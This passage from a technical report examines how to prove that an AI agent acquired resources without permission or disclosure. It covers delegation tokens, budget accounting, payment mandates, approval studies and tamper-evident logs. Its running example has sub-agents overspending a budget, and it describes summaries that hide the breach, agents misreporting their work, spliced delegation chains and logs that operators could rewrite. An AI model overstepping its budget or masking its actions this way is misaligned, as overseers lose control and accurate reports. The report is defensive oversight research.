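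These measures work less well for a halt inquiry. To add up an agent's spending, an inspector has to link its purchases across providers, which Flanagan wants to prevent. The objection is weaker when an AI company runs agents in its own laboratory, because the people behind them are employees doing their jobs. It is much stronger when a customer of the developer runs the agents, because a foreign government could learn what private citizens asked their agents to do.

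A possible compromise is to give each agent a different pseudonym at each provider. The operator would keep the table linking each agent's pseudonyms and disclose only the relevant rows in an inquiry, but it would then control crucial evidence. If the operator gave an outside party a hash of the table each time it added a pseudonym, it could not rewrite the table later without detection, though it could still leave an agent out.

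## Issuing signed permissions and passing them between agents

Suppose the inspector has established that the third sub-agent placed a particular order on Wednesday. The inspector must then find a grant that covers that order, and rule T-1 accepts only grants that a person at the operator approved beforehand.

### One grant, from request to order

*Credential Delegation Protocol for AI Agents in Multi-System Environments* (Sweeney, 2026) describes the whole path of a permission grant. It is an individual proposal to the IETF that no working group has adopted, and it builds on OAuth, the family of standards behind the screens where people let one app use their account with another.

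In the budget example, the first agent asks the authorization server for permission to spend up to $10,000 on cloud computing. The operator has not approved anything that large in advance, so the authorization server sends the request to an engineer's registered phone. The engineer approves it (whether the screen described the request accurately is a separate question). The authorization server stores a record of the approval, then creates a token and signs it. The token has these fields:

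| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | auth.operator.example | The authorization server that issued the token |
| `sub` | engineer-17 | The person on whose behalf the agent acts |
| `act` | agent-1 | The agent that may use the token |
| `authorization_details` | Order servers on account 4471, at most $10,000 | The permitted operation, the resource and the limits |
| `cnf` | Hash of agent-1's public key | The key that the agent must prove it holds |
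| `iat` | November 2, 2026, 09:00 | Time of issue |
| `exp` | November 2, 2026, 09:15 | Expiry time |
| `jti` | token-0001 | A unique number for this token |
| `consent_id` | consent-118 | The engineer's approval |
| `credential_handle` | vault-9 | A pointer to the cloud credential, which the token doesn't contain |

The field names are Sweeney's, but the values and the dollar limit are invented. Sweeney's sample limits the number of calls and the size of the response instead.

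To order a server in Sweeney's design, the agent sends its token and a fresh signature made with its private key to the authorization server, which keeps the real cloud credential. The authorization server checks the token's signature and expiry, the agent's signature, and whether the token permits this operation. It then places the order itself and returns the provider's response to the agent.

This protects the credential but makes the provider's records less useful. As with a shared API key, the bill can't show which sub-agent requested each order. Only the authorization server's log can show that, and the operator may run that server. Sweeney allows for a later version in which providers that support the protocol receive a token naming the agent.

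Short-lived tokens can also let an agent exceed its spending limit. Sweeney recommends a lifetime of 15 minutes and allows an hour at most, so an agent working from Monday to Wednesday could use almost 300 tokens. If each one permits $10,000 and no system adds up spending across renewals, the agent could spend $10,000 every 15 minutes. The limit therefore has to apply to total spending under the engineer's approval. An inspector can group the tokens issued under that approval by their `consent_id` field.

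### Turning a sentence into limits

People seldom write permissions as structured fields. An engineer is more likely to tell an agent to rent whatever it needs for a load test, within reason. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit delegation, in which the user states a goal and the model works out which operations it covers. An inspector can't check a bill against "within reason" because the phrase doesn't set an amount.

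*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes three linked tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login, and the second describes the agent. The user personally signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and for how long. In Sweeney's design, only the authorization server signs, so whoever runs that server could issue a grant that no engineer had approved. A personal signature makes this harder, although in an AI company's own laboratory, the company also employs the engineer who signs.

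South and colleagues suggest setting the limits in three steps. The user writes the rule in ordinary language, a language model turns it into a structured policy, and the user corrects and approves the result. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write the directories about "projectAlpha" but keeps it out of the financial folders. The model's policy lists the projectAlpha resources and denies access to "financials2023". Conventional software then enforces the policy, so a confused or manipulated model can't bypass it.

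South and colleagues apply this mainly to resources, because software can list folders and accounts. A task such as drafting a financial report is much harder to reduce to a list of permitted operations. They consider natural language too imprecise to serve as the only control.

For the load test, the structured policy might name one cloud provider and two types of machine, limit total spending to $10,000 and expire on Friday. None of these terms were in the engineer's sentence. The model proposed them, and they became a permission when the engineer approved them, so much depends on how carefully the engineer read them. People who receive too many requests start approving them unread, which South and colleagues call "prompt fatigue". South and colleagues also allow the agent itself to do the translation, which means it drafts its own permissions. They leave tests of translation reliability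 to future work.

An inspector should treat the approved policy as the permission and keep the original sentence as evidence of what the engineer meant. The two can differ. For example, if the model fails to identify a financial folder because of its unusual name, the agent could read that folder under a valid grant that the engineer never meant to give.

### What a chain of tokens records

When the first agent gives part of its permission to a sub-agent, it can exchange its own token for a new one using the IETF standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, 2020). The new token's subject field names the person the work is done for, and its actor field names the party now acting. The actor field can also contain earlier actors, each nested inside the one that came after it. The third sub-agent's token would name engineer-17 as the subject and sub-agent 3 as the actor, with agent-1 nested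 inside as a prior actor.

Under RFC 8693, a service that receives this token must base its decision only on the main fields and the current actor, and prior actors are "informational only". A cloud provider that followed the standard therefore couldn't refuse sub-agent 3's order on the ground that an attacker had hijacked agent-1. An inspector can still read the history, but the actor field doesn't record what limit each earlier actor had or how much of it that actor passed on.

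The history can even be false. In February 2026, a post to the IETF's OAuth mailing list reported an attack called delegation chain splicing. As Sweeney describes it, a compromised intermediary submits a subject token from one delegation with an actor token from another and gets back a properly signed token for a delegation that never happened. In the budget example, a sub-agent's order could appear to trace back to an engineer who had nothing to do with it.

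Several drafts from 2026 try to fix this. Sweeney's authorization server signs a receipt for every handover, identifying both tokens, both agents and the permission passed on. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adds a list of signed records to the token, one for each handover between agents. The authorization server must sign each record, and the agent giving the permission should sign it too, so that a compromised server can't invent a handover by itself.

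Before issuing the new token, the authorization server in this scheme checks that the first agent's token is valid and allows delegation, that the receiving agent is genuine, and that the new permission is no wider than the old one. It should ask the user again if the receiving agent is new or the operation is risky, such as a payment. A standing authorization can make this unnecessary, in which case the server should log its decision not to ask.

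If every field were filled in, such a chain would give an inspector most of the information about a handover needed for a halt inquiry. But Liu and colleagues make the limits at each step optional and recommend but don't require the agent's signature, so a valid chain may contain little more than names and times. Their draft also covers only straight chains, not cases where two agents pass permissions to a third.

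Other drafts deal with narrower problems. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) defines six profiles for preserving and checking the delegation path. The profiles differ in how much of the path they disclose. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent format for the actor field across several kinds of token. Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. Until some of them become standards, an inspector has to find out which scheme each operator used and which optional fields it filled in.

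### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

Attenuation is the rule that agents may narrow a permission when they pass it on but never widen it. In the schemes above, the authorization server enforces this rule at every handover, which takes time and fails if the server is unreachable. Macaroons, a token format from 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting the server.

A macaroon relies on a keyed hash, written HMAC, which only someone who has the key can compute. The issuer takes a secret key *k* and computes *h*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token identifier). To add the restriction "at most $4,000", the holder uses the existing hash as the key and computes *h*₁ = HMAC(*h*₀, restriction). The holder then passes on the identifier, the restriction and *h*₁, but not *h*₀. The recipient can add more restrictions in the same way. Removing one would require *h*₀, which the recipient can't work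 out from *h*₁. A verifier that has *k* recomputes the hashes in order and accepts the request if the final hash matches and the request meets every restriction.

Every verifier of a macaroon needs the secret key, and anyone with the key can create macaroons. Prakash (2026) points out in *AIP* that this makes each verifier a potential forger. In a halt inquiry, a provider that checked the operator's macaroons could also have made them, so a macaroon alone wouldn't prove that the operator granted anything.

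Later formats, such as UCAN and Biscuit, avoid this by using public-key signatures. UCAN nests each token inside the next, so its tokens grow quadratically with the number of handovers. Biscuit instead adds a signed block for each handover. Prakash builds on Biscuit, adding a way to identify each agent and an optional final block for the result and cost. In Prakash's tests, the system rejected all 600 attempted attacks. Each handover added 340–380 bytes, and verification took less than a millisecond even after five handovers, so computing overhead is not much of an obstacle.

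Offline narrowing also creates a problem for a halt inspector, because the authorization server gets no record of the new token. If the first agent had made its four $4,000 tokens this way, the grant log would contain only the original $10,000 grant. The inspector would have to get the other tokens from the agents or from the providers that accepted them, and might never learn of a token that no agent had used. Sweeney involves the authorization server in every handover partly so that it can check and revoke each grant.

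### How $10,000 became $16,000

The four sub-agents would pass every check described so far, because each check compares a grant only with the one above it. Attenuation requires only that each limit *b*ᵢ be no larger than the budget *B*, so total spending can still exceed *B*.

The difference matters for permissions that use something up. Two agents can both have valid permission to read the same file. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two agents can also both have permission to spend the last $500, but only one of them can do so within the budget. They note that the budget field in Prakash's tokens sets a limit for each token, so other software has to track the total.

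The operator could prevent the overspending in several ways. The table assumes that each sub-agent tries to spend $3,500 and can buy any amount up to its limit.

| Rule | Limits for the four sub-agents | Total spent |
|---|---|---|
| Each limit must be below $10,000 | $4,000 each | $14,000 |
| The limits must add up to no more than $10,000, all set on Monday | $4,000, $4,000, $2,000, $0 | $9,000 |
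| As above, but each sub-agent returns unspent money before the next one starts | $4,000, $4,000, $3,000, $0 | $10,000 |
| Every purchase is deducted from one shared total | $4,000 each | $10,000 |

Dividing the budget in advance is easy to check because the inspector only has to add up the grants. But it can leave money with sub-agents that don't need it, in this case $1,000 held by the first two. A shared total avoids this, but the system must check the balance and deduct the price in a single step. Otherwise, two sub-agents could each see $1,000 left and each place a $900 order.

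In this example, the bank would be a good place to keep the total, because the agents can use only one card. A $10,000 limit on that card would apply even if the tokens allowed more spending, and the developer couldn't rewrite the bank's records. But cloud bills often arrive after the machines have run, so the bank or provider would need to set aside the maximum charge when the agent places the order.

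Returning unspent money to a budget can cause overspending. Zhu and Wang describe a budget of two paid actions, one for agent A and one for agent B. B uses its action. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost, so the controlling software assumes that A has failed and returns its unused action to the budget. B spends that one too, and then A's original payment goes through. The agents have made three payments on a budget of two, even though each calculation looked right at the time.

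The remedy is to keep money reserved until the system has authenticated proof of what happened. If no proof arrives, the system writes the money off. The amounts that are available, in transit, reserved, uncertain, spent and written off must always add up to the amount issued. Zhu and Wang prove that this keeps spending within the budget, and their protocol held up in local tests with crashes, retries and duplicate messages. The proof assumes that every payment passes through a trusted gateway, so it doesn't cover an agent that has another way to pay. They also show that agents that lose contact with each other can't safely keep spending from one undivided budget, so each agent's share has to be set in advance.

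The design in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) also keeps a running count of how much of the budget has been used. Each agent inherits the count from the agent that started it, so passing a task down a chain doesn't reset the budget. But Muruaga's proof covers only a single chain, and sub-agents running in parallel form separate chains. Unless the gateway keeps one count for all of them, each could start with the same balance. The design's rules against dangerous combinations of actions apply only within a session, and in Muruaga's tests an attack split across sessions got through. A budget that restarted with each session would have the same weakness.

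### Tying a permission to one purchase

A limit on total spending does not restrict what the money buys, and permissions that cover only kinds of action can let many harmful actions through. Muruaga tested rules that forbid certain combinations of actions, such as reading private data and then sending it outside, against InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 attacks on AI agents. The rules blocked all 544 attempts to steal data, but 60.4% of the 510 attempts to cause direct harm succeeded, because each needed only one permitted kind of action with harmful arguments (details such as a payment's recipient and amount). For high-impact actions, Muruaga therefore adds a single-use approval token tied to the exact action and its arguments.

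Payment companies need something similar when an agent shops for a customer. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards group, as AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* records. The protocol uses mandates, which are signed permissions to make a purchase. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase with the user present works as follows:

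1. The agent assembles an order, and the merchant signs a description of it, including the price.
2. A screen that no language model controls shows the order to the user.
3. The user signs two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment, each tied to the merchant's description by its hash.
4. The merchant and the payment companies check the mandates and return receipts for the purchase and the payment.

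If the user approved one server for 300 hours at $3 an hour and the agent tried to change the order to 600 hours, the hash would no longer match and the merchant would have to reject the order. The mandates and receipts would let an inspector connect a specific order with a specific permission. Because companies other than the developer would hold copies, these records would be far better evidence than a general grant and a log entry.

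When the user is absent, their signature is linked less closely to the order. The user signs an open mandate, which sets conditions such as a maximum price and contains the agent's public key. The agent later signs a closed mandate for an order that meets those conditions. To prevent the agent from approving several orders under one open mandate, the protocol forbids it to present another closed mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one. The agent is responsible for following this rule, even though the specification treats it as a potential attacker.

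AP2's *Payment Mandate* provides a budget, which limits the total an agent can spend when it uses the same mandate repeatedly. Some party has to add up the payments to enforce that limit. The company that supplies the payment credential is a natural choice because it has to approve each payment.

AP2 version 0.2 wouldn't settle the running example, because it leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope. It also covers only purchases. There is no merchant to sign anything when an agent copies a password or starts a copy of itself on a machine it already controls.

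### Broad, batch and per-action grants

An operator could permit the same 20 servers in three ways.

| | Broad grant | Batch grant | Per-action grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Up to $10,000 on cloud computing this week | Up to 20 servers of one type from one provider, at no more than $500 each | One server from one provider for a stated time and price, identified by the order's hash |
| Human approvals | 1 | 1 | 20 |
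| The inspector's work | Add up spending by every sub-agent at every provider | Count the servers and check their type and price | Match each order with its own grant |
| What could still go wrong | The agent buys servers that have nothing to do with the task | The agent orders a 21st server because no system keeps count | A tired engineer approves an order unread |

Broad grants are the easiest to issue and the least informative, since almost any purchase falls within them. A developer could also use them to get around a halt trigger. Per-action grants leave the inspector very little to interpret, but a company running thousands of agents couldn't have people read every request.

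Muruaga's measurements suggest that the checks take little computing time and that their larger drawback is unfinished work. The authorization check took 0.24 milliseconds or less in 99% of cases. Across 949 test cases from AgentDojo, another set of agent tasks and attacks, the full set of checks lowered the share of user tasks completed by 13.9 percentage points when the system refused every action that needed approval. The drop was 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. Real people would also take time to answer and would sometimes make the wrong decision.

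Surapani and colleagues recommend matching the method to the risk. An agent could read low-risk data with a narrow token, a gateway would check medium-risk operations, and a person would approve payments, deletions and changes to permissions. The ranking should be somewhat different for a halt trigger. Renting another small server is a payment, but a batch grant with a reliable count would be enough. A new credential or a copy of the agent may cost nothing, but it should require its own approval because the agent can use it to get around all the other limits.

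### Revoked, expired and unwritten permissions

An operator that notices the overspending on Wednesday will want to cancel the grants. Under Sweeney's draft, the authorization server must invalidate the chosen token within one second and every token derived from it within five, and must record the revocation and its time. A provider that checks offline tokens without contacting the issuer may not learn of the revocation, so it could keep accepting the token until it expires.

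Revoking a grant doesn't return what the agent has already acquired. A server that the sub-agent rented on Tuesday under a valid grant may still be running, and costing $3 an hour, after the operator revokes the grant on Wednesday. Rule T-1 covers acquiring the server but not keeping it. If the parties want the trigger to cover an agent that keeps resources after losing permission, they have to write a separate rule with a deadline for releasing them.

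Expiry raises a similar question. A sub-agent might place an order two seconds before its grant expires, and the provider might accept it two seconds after. The claim should specify which of those times counts and whose clock to use. A grant can also outlast its purpose, which Surapani and colleagues call authorization decay. If the load test ends on Wednesday and the grant runs until Friday, renting a server on Thursday is still permitted, although nobody needs it. Some grants may have no end date, since AP2 doesn't require an expiry time in a payment mandate.

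The evidence can also expire. Sweeney requires the authorization server to keep approval records for at least 90 days. An inspector looking into a purchase four months later might find that the record a token's `consent_id` refers to has been deleted, and couldn't tell whether an engineer had ever approved the purchase. An agreement with a halt trigger would need to require that approval records be kept for at least as long as an inquiry can look back.

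Some permissions are never written down. Suppose the engineer saw on Wednesday morning that the budget was nearly gone and told a colleague on a call to let the agents carry on. The operator authorized the extra $4,000 in the ordinary sense, but not under T-1, because no grant exists. This is harsh on an honest company, but if spoken permission counted, a developer could claim it for any purchase after the fact. The engineer could have avoided the problem by taking a minute to approve a second grant. A written grant that turned up only after an inquiry had begun would also be suspect, because it could have been created after the purchase.

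Many tools that agents use don't require permission. Prakash cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. Anything an agent acquired through such a tool would lack a grant and count as unauthorized under T-1, even if it was harmless. For a trigger to apply fairly, the operator would first have to put those tools behind a gateway that requires a grant and records it.

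## Recording what the operator was told

An acquisition without a grant can still satisfy rule T-1 if a report of it reaches the operator within 72 hours. A grant is not evidence that the operator received such a report. The engineer's approval of $10,000 in spending on Monday doesn't show that anyone knew what the agents had spent by Wednesday.

Technical standards focus much more on permission than on disclosure. Kasselman and colleagues' minimum audit record has no field for a notice to the operator, so a company could keep the full record and still have no evidence that the operator was notified.

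### Five events between the agent and the reader

People may say that an operator "was told" once any of five things has happened.

| Event | What could record it | What may still have gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote a report | The harness's log, with the text or its hash | The report never left the machine |
| The harness sent it | The log of outgoing messages | The address was wrong, or the receiving server rejected the message |
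| It arrived | The receiving server's log and stored copy | Nobody checks that mailbox |
| A person opened it | A read notice, or an acknowledgment from the person's own device | The person clicked without reading |
| The person understood it | Nothing | |

Even careful-looking behaviour is poor evidence of understanding. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people supervise a coding agent while wearing eye-tracking glasses. In 71 tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks didn't catch. Participants failed to fix it in 43 of them, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had done some checking of their own, and in five tasks their checks exposed the defect but they didn't recognize it. Eye movements didn't reliably show who had reviewed the code effectively. People would probably do better with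 a clear spending report, because noticing that $14,000 is more than $10,000 is easier than finding a bug. But an inspector still couldn't prove that a particular engineer had understood the report.

A halt trigger should therefore depend on whether a report arrives, because the agent and its harness can control that but not whether an engineer reads it. If the trigger required reading, an acquisition that the agent reported honestly could count as concealed because an engineer had the day off. An operator that ignores reports is a separate problem, which an agreement could address by requiring a named person to acknowledge each notice within a day.

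### Proving that a report arrived

Non-repudiation means that a party can't credibly deny something it did. The harness's signature on a report shows that the harness wrote it, and an operator who signs a receipt containing the report's hash can't credibly deny having received the report.

Getting both signatures is an old problem. A recipient that gets the report before signing can read it and refuse to sign, but one that signs first acknowledges a message it hasn't seen. The usual solution is a trusted go-between, like a letter carrier who hands over certified mail only in exchange for a signature.

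In an ordinary dispute, the recipient of a message may want to deny that it arrived, but a developer facing a halt wants to show that it did. If the same company runs the harness and the mail server, it can create both the report and the receipt on Friday and date them Wednesday. Signatures that stop the sender and recipient from deceiving each other don't stop them from deceiving an inspector together. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) offers a suitable standard. It defines non-repudiation for agents to mean that neither the agent nor its operator can later change the record of who acted, what happened or in what order without detection, but it doesn't specify a mechanism.

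*Notarized Agents* (2026) points out that several existing receipt schemes keep the signing key on the operator's side, and proposes that the receiver sign receipts instead. This works well for a purchase, where the receiver is a cloud provider. But when an agent reports to the operator, the operator is the receiver and would again be the one signing.

An outside party therefore has to establish the time. The operator's mail server could send a hash of each report to a timestamping service as soon as the report arrives. The service would return a signed record of the hash and the time, without receiving the report itself. The record would show that this exact text existed by then, but not that it was in the operator's mailbox. An outside mail provider could show both that the text existed by then and that it was in the mailbox.

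The receipt also has to include the message's text. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, requires a receipt to include the approver's identity, the decision and the time, but not the text that the approver saw. An inspector who knows only that an engineer clicked "approve" at 2:02 p.m. can't tell whether the message mentioned the budget.

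### A click in the agent's window and an approval on a phone

In the email case, a confirmation in the agent's chat window didn't count as a grant, because the agent's own interface had written the record. According to Zhao and colleagues, the record shows only that the interface logged a confirmation under the user's account. The IETF draft therefore requires a grant from the authorization server to back any such confirmation.

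The draft suggests using an existing standard, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), to obtain an out-of-band approval, meaning one that travels through a channel separate from the agent's. As in Sweeney's design, the authorization server sends the request to the person's phone and issues the grant only if the person approves the request there. Kasselman and colleagues admit that CIBA doesn't fit well when an agent needs confirmation partway through a task, which is when a budget is likely to run out.

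A separate phone is of limited use if the agent writes the text on its screen. An engineer might see "Continue the load test?" when the actual request is to rent another server for $900. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) proposes a gateway, outside the agent's control, that writes the message from the order. The phone signs a hash of the order, and the gateway can place only that order. European payment rules similarly require that the payer see the amount and the payee, and changing either invalidates the approval.

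Kodathala and colleagues tested the idea with 15 language models acting as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent described its own request, and 98% when the gateway described it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. A second device gave no measurable improvement over a trusted message on the same machine, so who writes the text may matter more than where it appears. No people took part, so the figures don't show how human approvers would behave.

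Kodathala and colleagues reviewed ten systems for running agents and found none that produced an approval record an outsider could verify. In their own design, the phone's security hardware signs the hash without displaying the order, so the signature shows that the engineer's device approved the order, but not that the engineer saw an accurate description of it. Surapani and colleagues consider it achievable to prove that someone with the key signed, but proving that a person understood and intended the result is an open problem, and they argue that more cryptography can't solve it.

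### How closely people read requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. People working on their own code might have been more careful. Anthropic published the results to support replacing manual approval with an automated check.

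In real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that they read some messages much more closely than others.

People also approve purchases they didn't request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. Depending on the permission system, participants approved 40% to 67% of those actions when asked. They approved an unrequested $12 travel insurance policy 35% to 61% of the time. No real money was at stake, and some participants may have liked the idea of insurance.

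Survey results are similar, although people may overstate how careful they are. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% of 115 practitioners said they read requests carefully, and about a third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Only 20% reported logging or auditing what their agents did.

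A careless approval can still create a valid grant, so it counts as permission under T-1. But such an approval is weak evidence that the operator knew what the agent was acquiring, and a developer shouldn't be able to offer it in place of a report.

### Four reports of the same overspending

At 2 p.m. on Wednesday, the third sub-agent places a $900 order that raises total spending from $9,600 to $10,500. The fourth sub-agent then spends another $3,500. The operator might learn of this in four ways.

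At 1:55 p.m., the agent could warn the engineer that its next order will exceed the budget by $500. She could stop the order or approve it by issuing a new grant. If she doesn't answer and the agent buys anyway, the purchase is disclosed but unauthorized. The warning should count as disclosure only if a second message confirms what the agent bought, because an agent could announce one server and rent four.

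If the notice arrives at 3 p.m., the engineer can't prevent the order, but she may still stop the fourth sub-agent before it spends much. The notice should therefore count as disclosure, but it can't count as permission, even if she clicks "OK". Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a checkpoint after payment "records consent too late". An hour's delay would also be too long for notice of a stolen credential or a copy of the agent, which could do serious harm within minutes.

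The same facts could appear on line 900 of a daily summary, after 899 lines about routine file changes. T-1 as written would accept this, because the report is timely and accurate. The report shouldn't count, since almost nobody would find the overspending. Shorter summaries don't fully solve the problem because, as Shi and DiFranzo warn, they can hide the point at which the decisive action occurred.

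Finally, a short summary could list each sub-agent as having spent $3,500 of its $4,000 limit, without giving the total. Every figure would be correct, and all four sub-agents would appear to be within their limits. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes the general difficulty that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. Here, judging the purchases requires comparing the $14,000 total with the $10,000 budget. Because the summary discloses the purchases but not the breach, it shouldn't count as telling the operator about the breach.

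A second version of T-1 could separate these cases by accepting a report of an over-budget purchase only if it:

- reaches an address named in advance by a set deadline, with an outside party's timestamp
- gives the order number and price
- states the total so far and the limit that the agent exceeded
- puts these facts in a separate notice or at the top of the report

| Report | T-1, version 1 | T-1, version 2 |
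|---|---|---|
| Five minutes before the order | Unclear, because the rule sets no earliest time | Counts if a confirmation follows |
| An hour after the order | Counts | Counts |
| Line 900 of a daily summary | Counts | Doesn't count |
| Summary without the total | Counts | Doesn't count |

The deadline could be a day for a server and a few minutes for a credential or a copy of the agent. The figures should come from the system that keeps the shared total, because agents sometimes write false accounts of their own work.

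### When there are too many notices

One objection to requiring more notices is that people become less likely to read each one. The decline in Anthropic's experiment supports this, as does *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 user reports about agents and file systems. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of the reports and uninformative requests in 31. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative requests drive people to allow everything.

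Sending fewer requests may not be enough, though. In Yan's study, people who set their own rules in advance received 10.9 requests on average, compared with 18 for those who had to approve every action. But the rule-setters approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the other group. The comparison is imperfect because the rule-setters' own rules determined which actions they saw.

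A better approach is to log every acquisition for the inspector and notify a person only when an agent exceeds a limit. The $14,000 paid for at least 16 purchases, since none cost more than $900, and at least five of them went over the budget. If a company ran 1,000 jobs with at least ten purchases each, and ten of those jobs went over budget as this one did, sending a notice for every purchase would produce at least 10,000 messages, while sending them only for over-budget purchases could produce as few as 50. The developer could still prevent these notices by setting very high limits, so the parties would have to agree on the limits.

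### Reports that only an AI system reads

An operator might also have another AI model read the reports, which could catch things that tired people miss. In the experiment where human testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of them.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, however, the model that does the checking sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reports or explanations, which might persuade it to allow something harmful. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user's consent covered the action, a judgement that a halt inquiry would also depend on.

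An AI model should therefore not be the only recipient of a report under T-1. It might discard or soften a notice before any person could see it, and it might be the same model as the agent. A copy should go directly to an address that a named person is responsible for. Anthropic's system has a comparable fixed rule. It stops the agent and escalates to a person after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session.

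The AI reader also needs to see the original grant. A sub-agent gets its instructions from the first agent instead of the user, so a task can look fully authorized even if no person asked for it. Anthropic runs its check both when an agent delegates work and when the sub-agent acts. In the budget example, a model that saw only the fourth sub-agent's instructions would find $3,500 spent against a $4,000 limit and have nothing to report.

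## Building a log in which later changes can be detected

Grants, receipts and reports usually end up in a log that the operator can edit. After learning of an inquiry, an operator could lower the recorded price of the third sub-agent's last order, or insert a warning that nobody sent. Cryptography can make such edits detectable, though it can't prevent them. Detecting edits is only useful if the original entries contained the facts an inspector needs.

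### What an entry has to hold

The third sub-agent's $900 order on Wednesday might produce this entry:

| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| Agent | sub-agent-3, started by agent-1 |
| Principal | engineer-17 |
| Grant | consent-118 |
| Action | Order a server |
| Arguments | One machine of type M, 300 hours, $3 an hour |
| Result | Accepted as order 7731, $900 charged |
| Time | November 4, 2026, 14:00:07 |
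| Shared reference | trace-5520, which the authorization server and cloud provider also record |

The arguments and the result need separate fields because they can differ. An agent may ask for one server and get two, or none. The harness should also log the request before sending it and add the result later. Otherwise, a crash just after sending could leave a server running with no log entry.

Kasselman and colleagues require audit records to be tamper-evident but don't specify a method. Their minimum fields include a shared reference and the decision to allow or refuse the action, but omit the result and all the arguments, including the price. Nian and colleagues distinguish between an action that is covered, because it appears in the log, and one that is recoverable, because an auditor can reconstruct what happened. An entry with only the minimum fields would cover the order but not make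 it recoverable.

*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record that meets the IETF draft's minimum and adds a hash of the request's contents. If the operator later produces the request, an inspector can check that it is the one the agent sent. The inspector can't work out the price from the hash alone, so the operator still has to keep the request.

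The entry also needs one exact encoding. Otherwise, two programs could record the same order with its fields arranged differently, or one could write the price as 900 and the other as 900.0, and the hashes would differ even though nobody had changed anything.

### A chain of hashes

The simplest protection is to make each entry's hash depend on all the entries before it. If *e*ᵢ is the *i*th entry, H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining two strings, then

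*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *e*ᵢ)

where *h*₀ is a fixed starting value. Suppose the operator changes the $900 in entry 3 to $400, so that the third sub-agent appears to have stopped exactly at the $10,000 budget. An inspector who recomputes *h*₃ gets a value that doesn't match the stored one. If the operator replaces *h*₃ as well, then *h*₄ no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log.

The operator can recompute the remaining hashes, because the formula isn't secret and an ordinary computer can recompute a million hashes in seconds. The result is a valid chain with a false price in it. The operator could also delete the last 50 entries, and the remaining chain would still be valid. Both changes can be detected if someone outside the operator's control already has a later hash from the original chain, because the new chain can't reproduce it.

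In 1999, Schneier and Kelsey published an early remedy, an audit log design in which the machine protects each entry with a secret key, derives the next key from that key by a one-way function, and erases the old one. An intruder who takes over the machine at noon can't forge the morning's entries, because their keys no longer exist. The design assumes that the machine was trustworthy that morning. A developer that planned to hide purchases could have kept a copy of the first key and used it to regenerate all the others.

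*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) assumes that the log's operator may be dishonest from the first entry, an assumption that suits a halt inquiry better. The operator must therefore keep proving its good conduct to outside auditors, at least one of whom must be incorruptible. With a hash chain, these proofs are large, because to show that one entry belongs to a chain ending in a known hash, the operator has to supply material for every later entry.

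### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree makes the proofs short by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs in pairs, until one hash is left. With four entries, it looks like this:

```
              root
            /      \
          AB        CD
         /  \      /  \
        A    B    C    D
        |    |    |    |
        e1   e2   e3   e4
```

Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give exact formulas, which for this tree are:

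- A = H(0 ‖ *e*₁), and likewise for B, C and D
- AB = H(1 ‖ A ‖ B) and CD = H(1 ‖ C ‖ D)
- root = H(1 ‖ AB ‖ CD)

The 0 and 1 are single bytes that mark entries and pairs, respectively, so that no one can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

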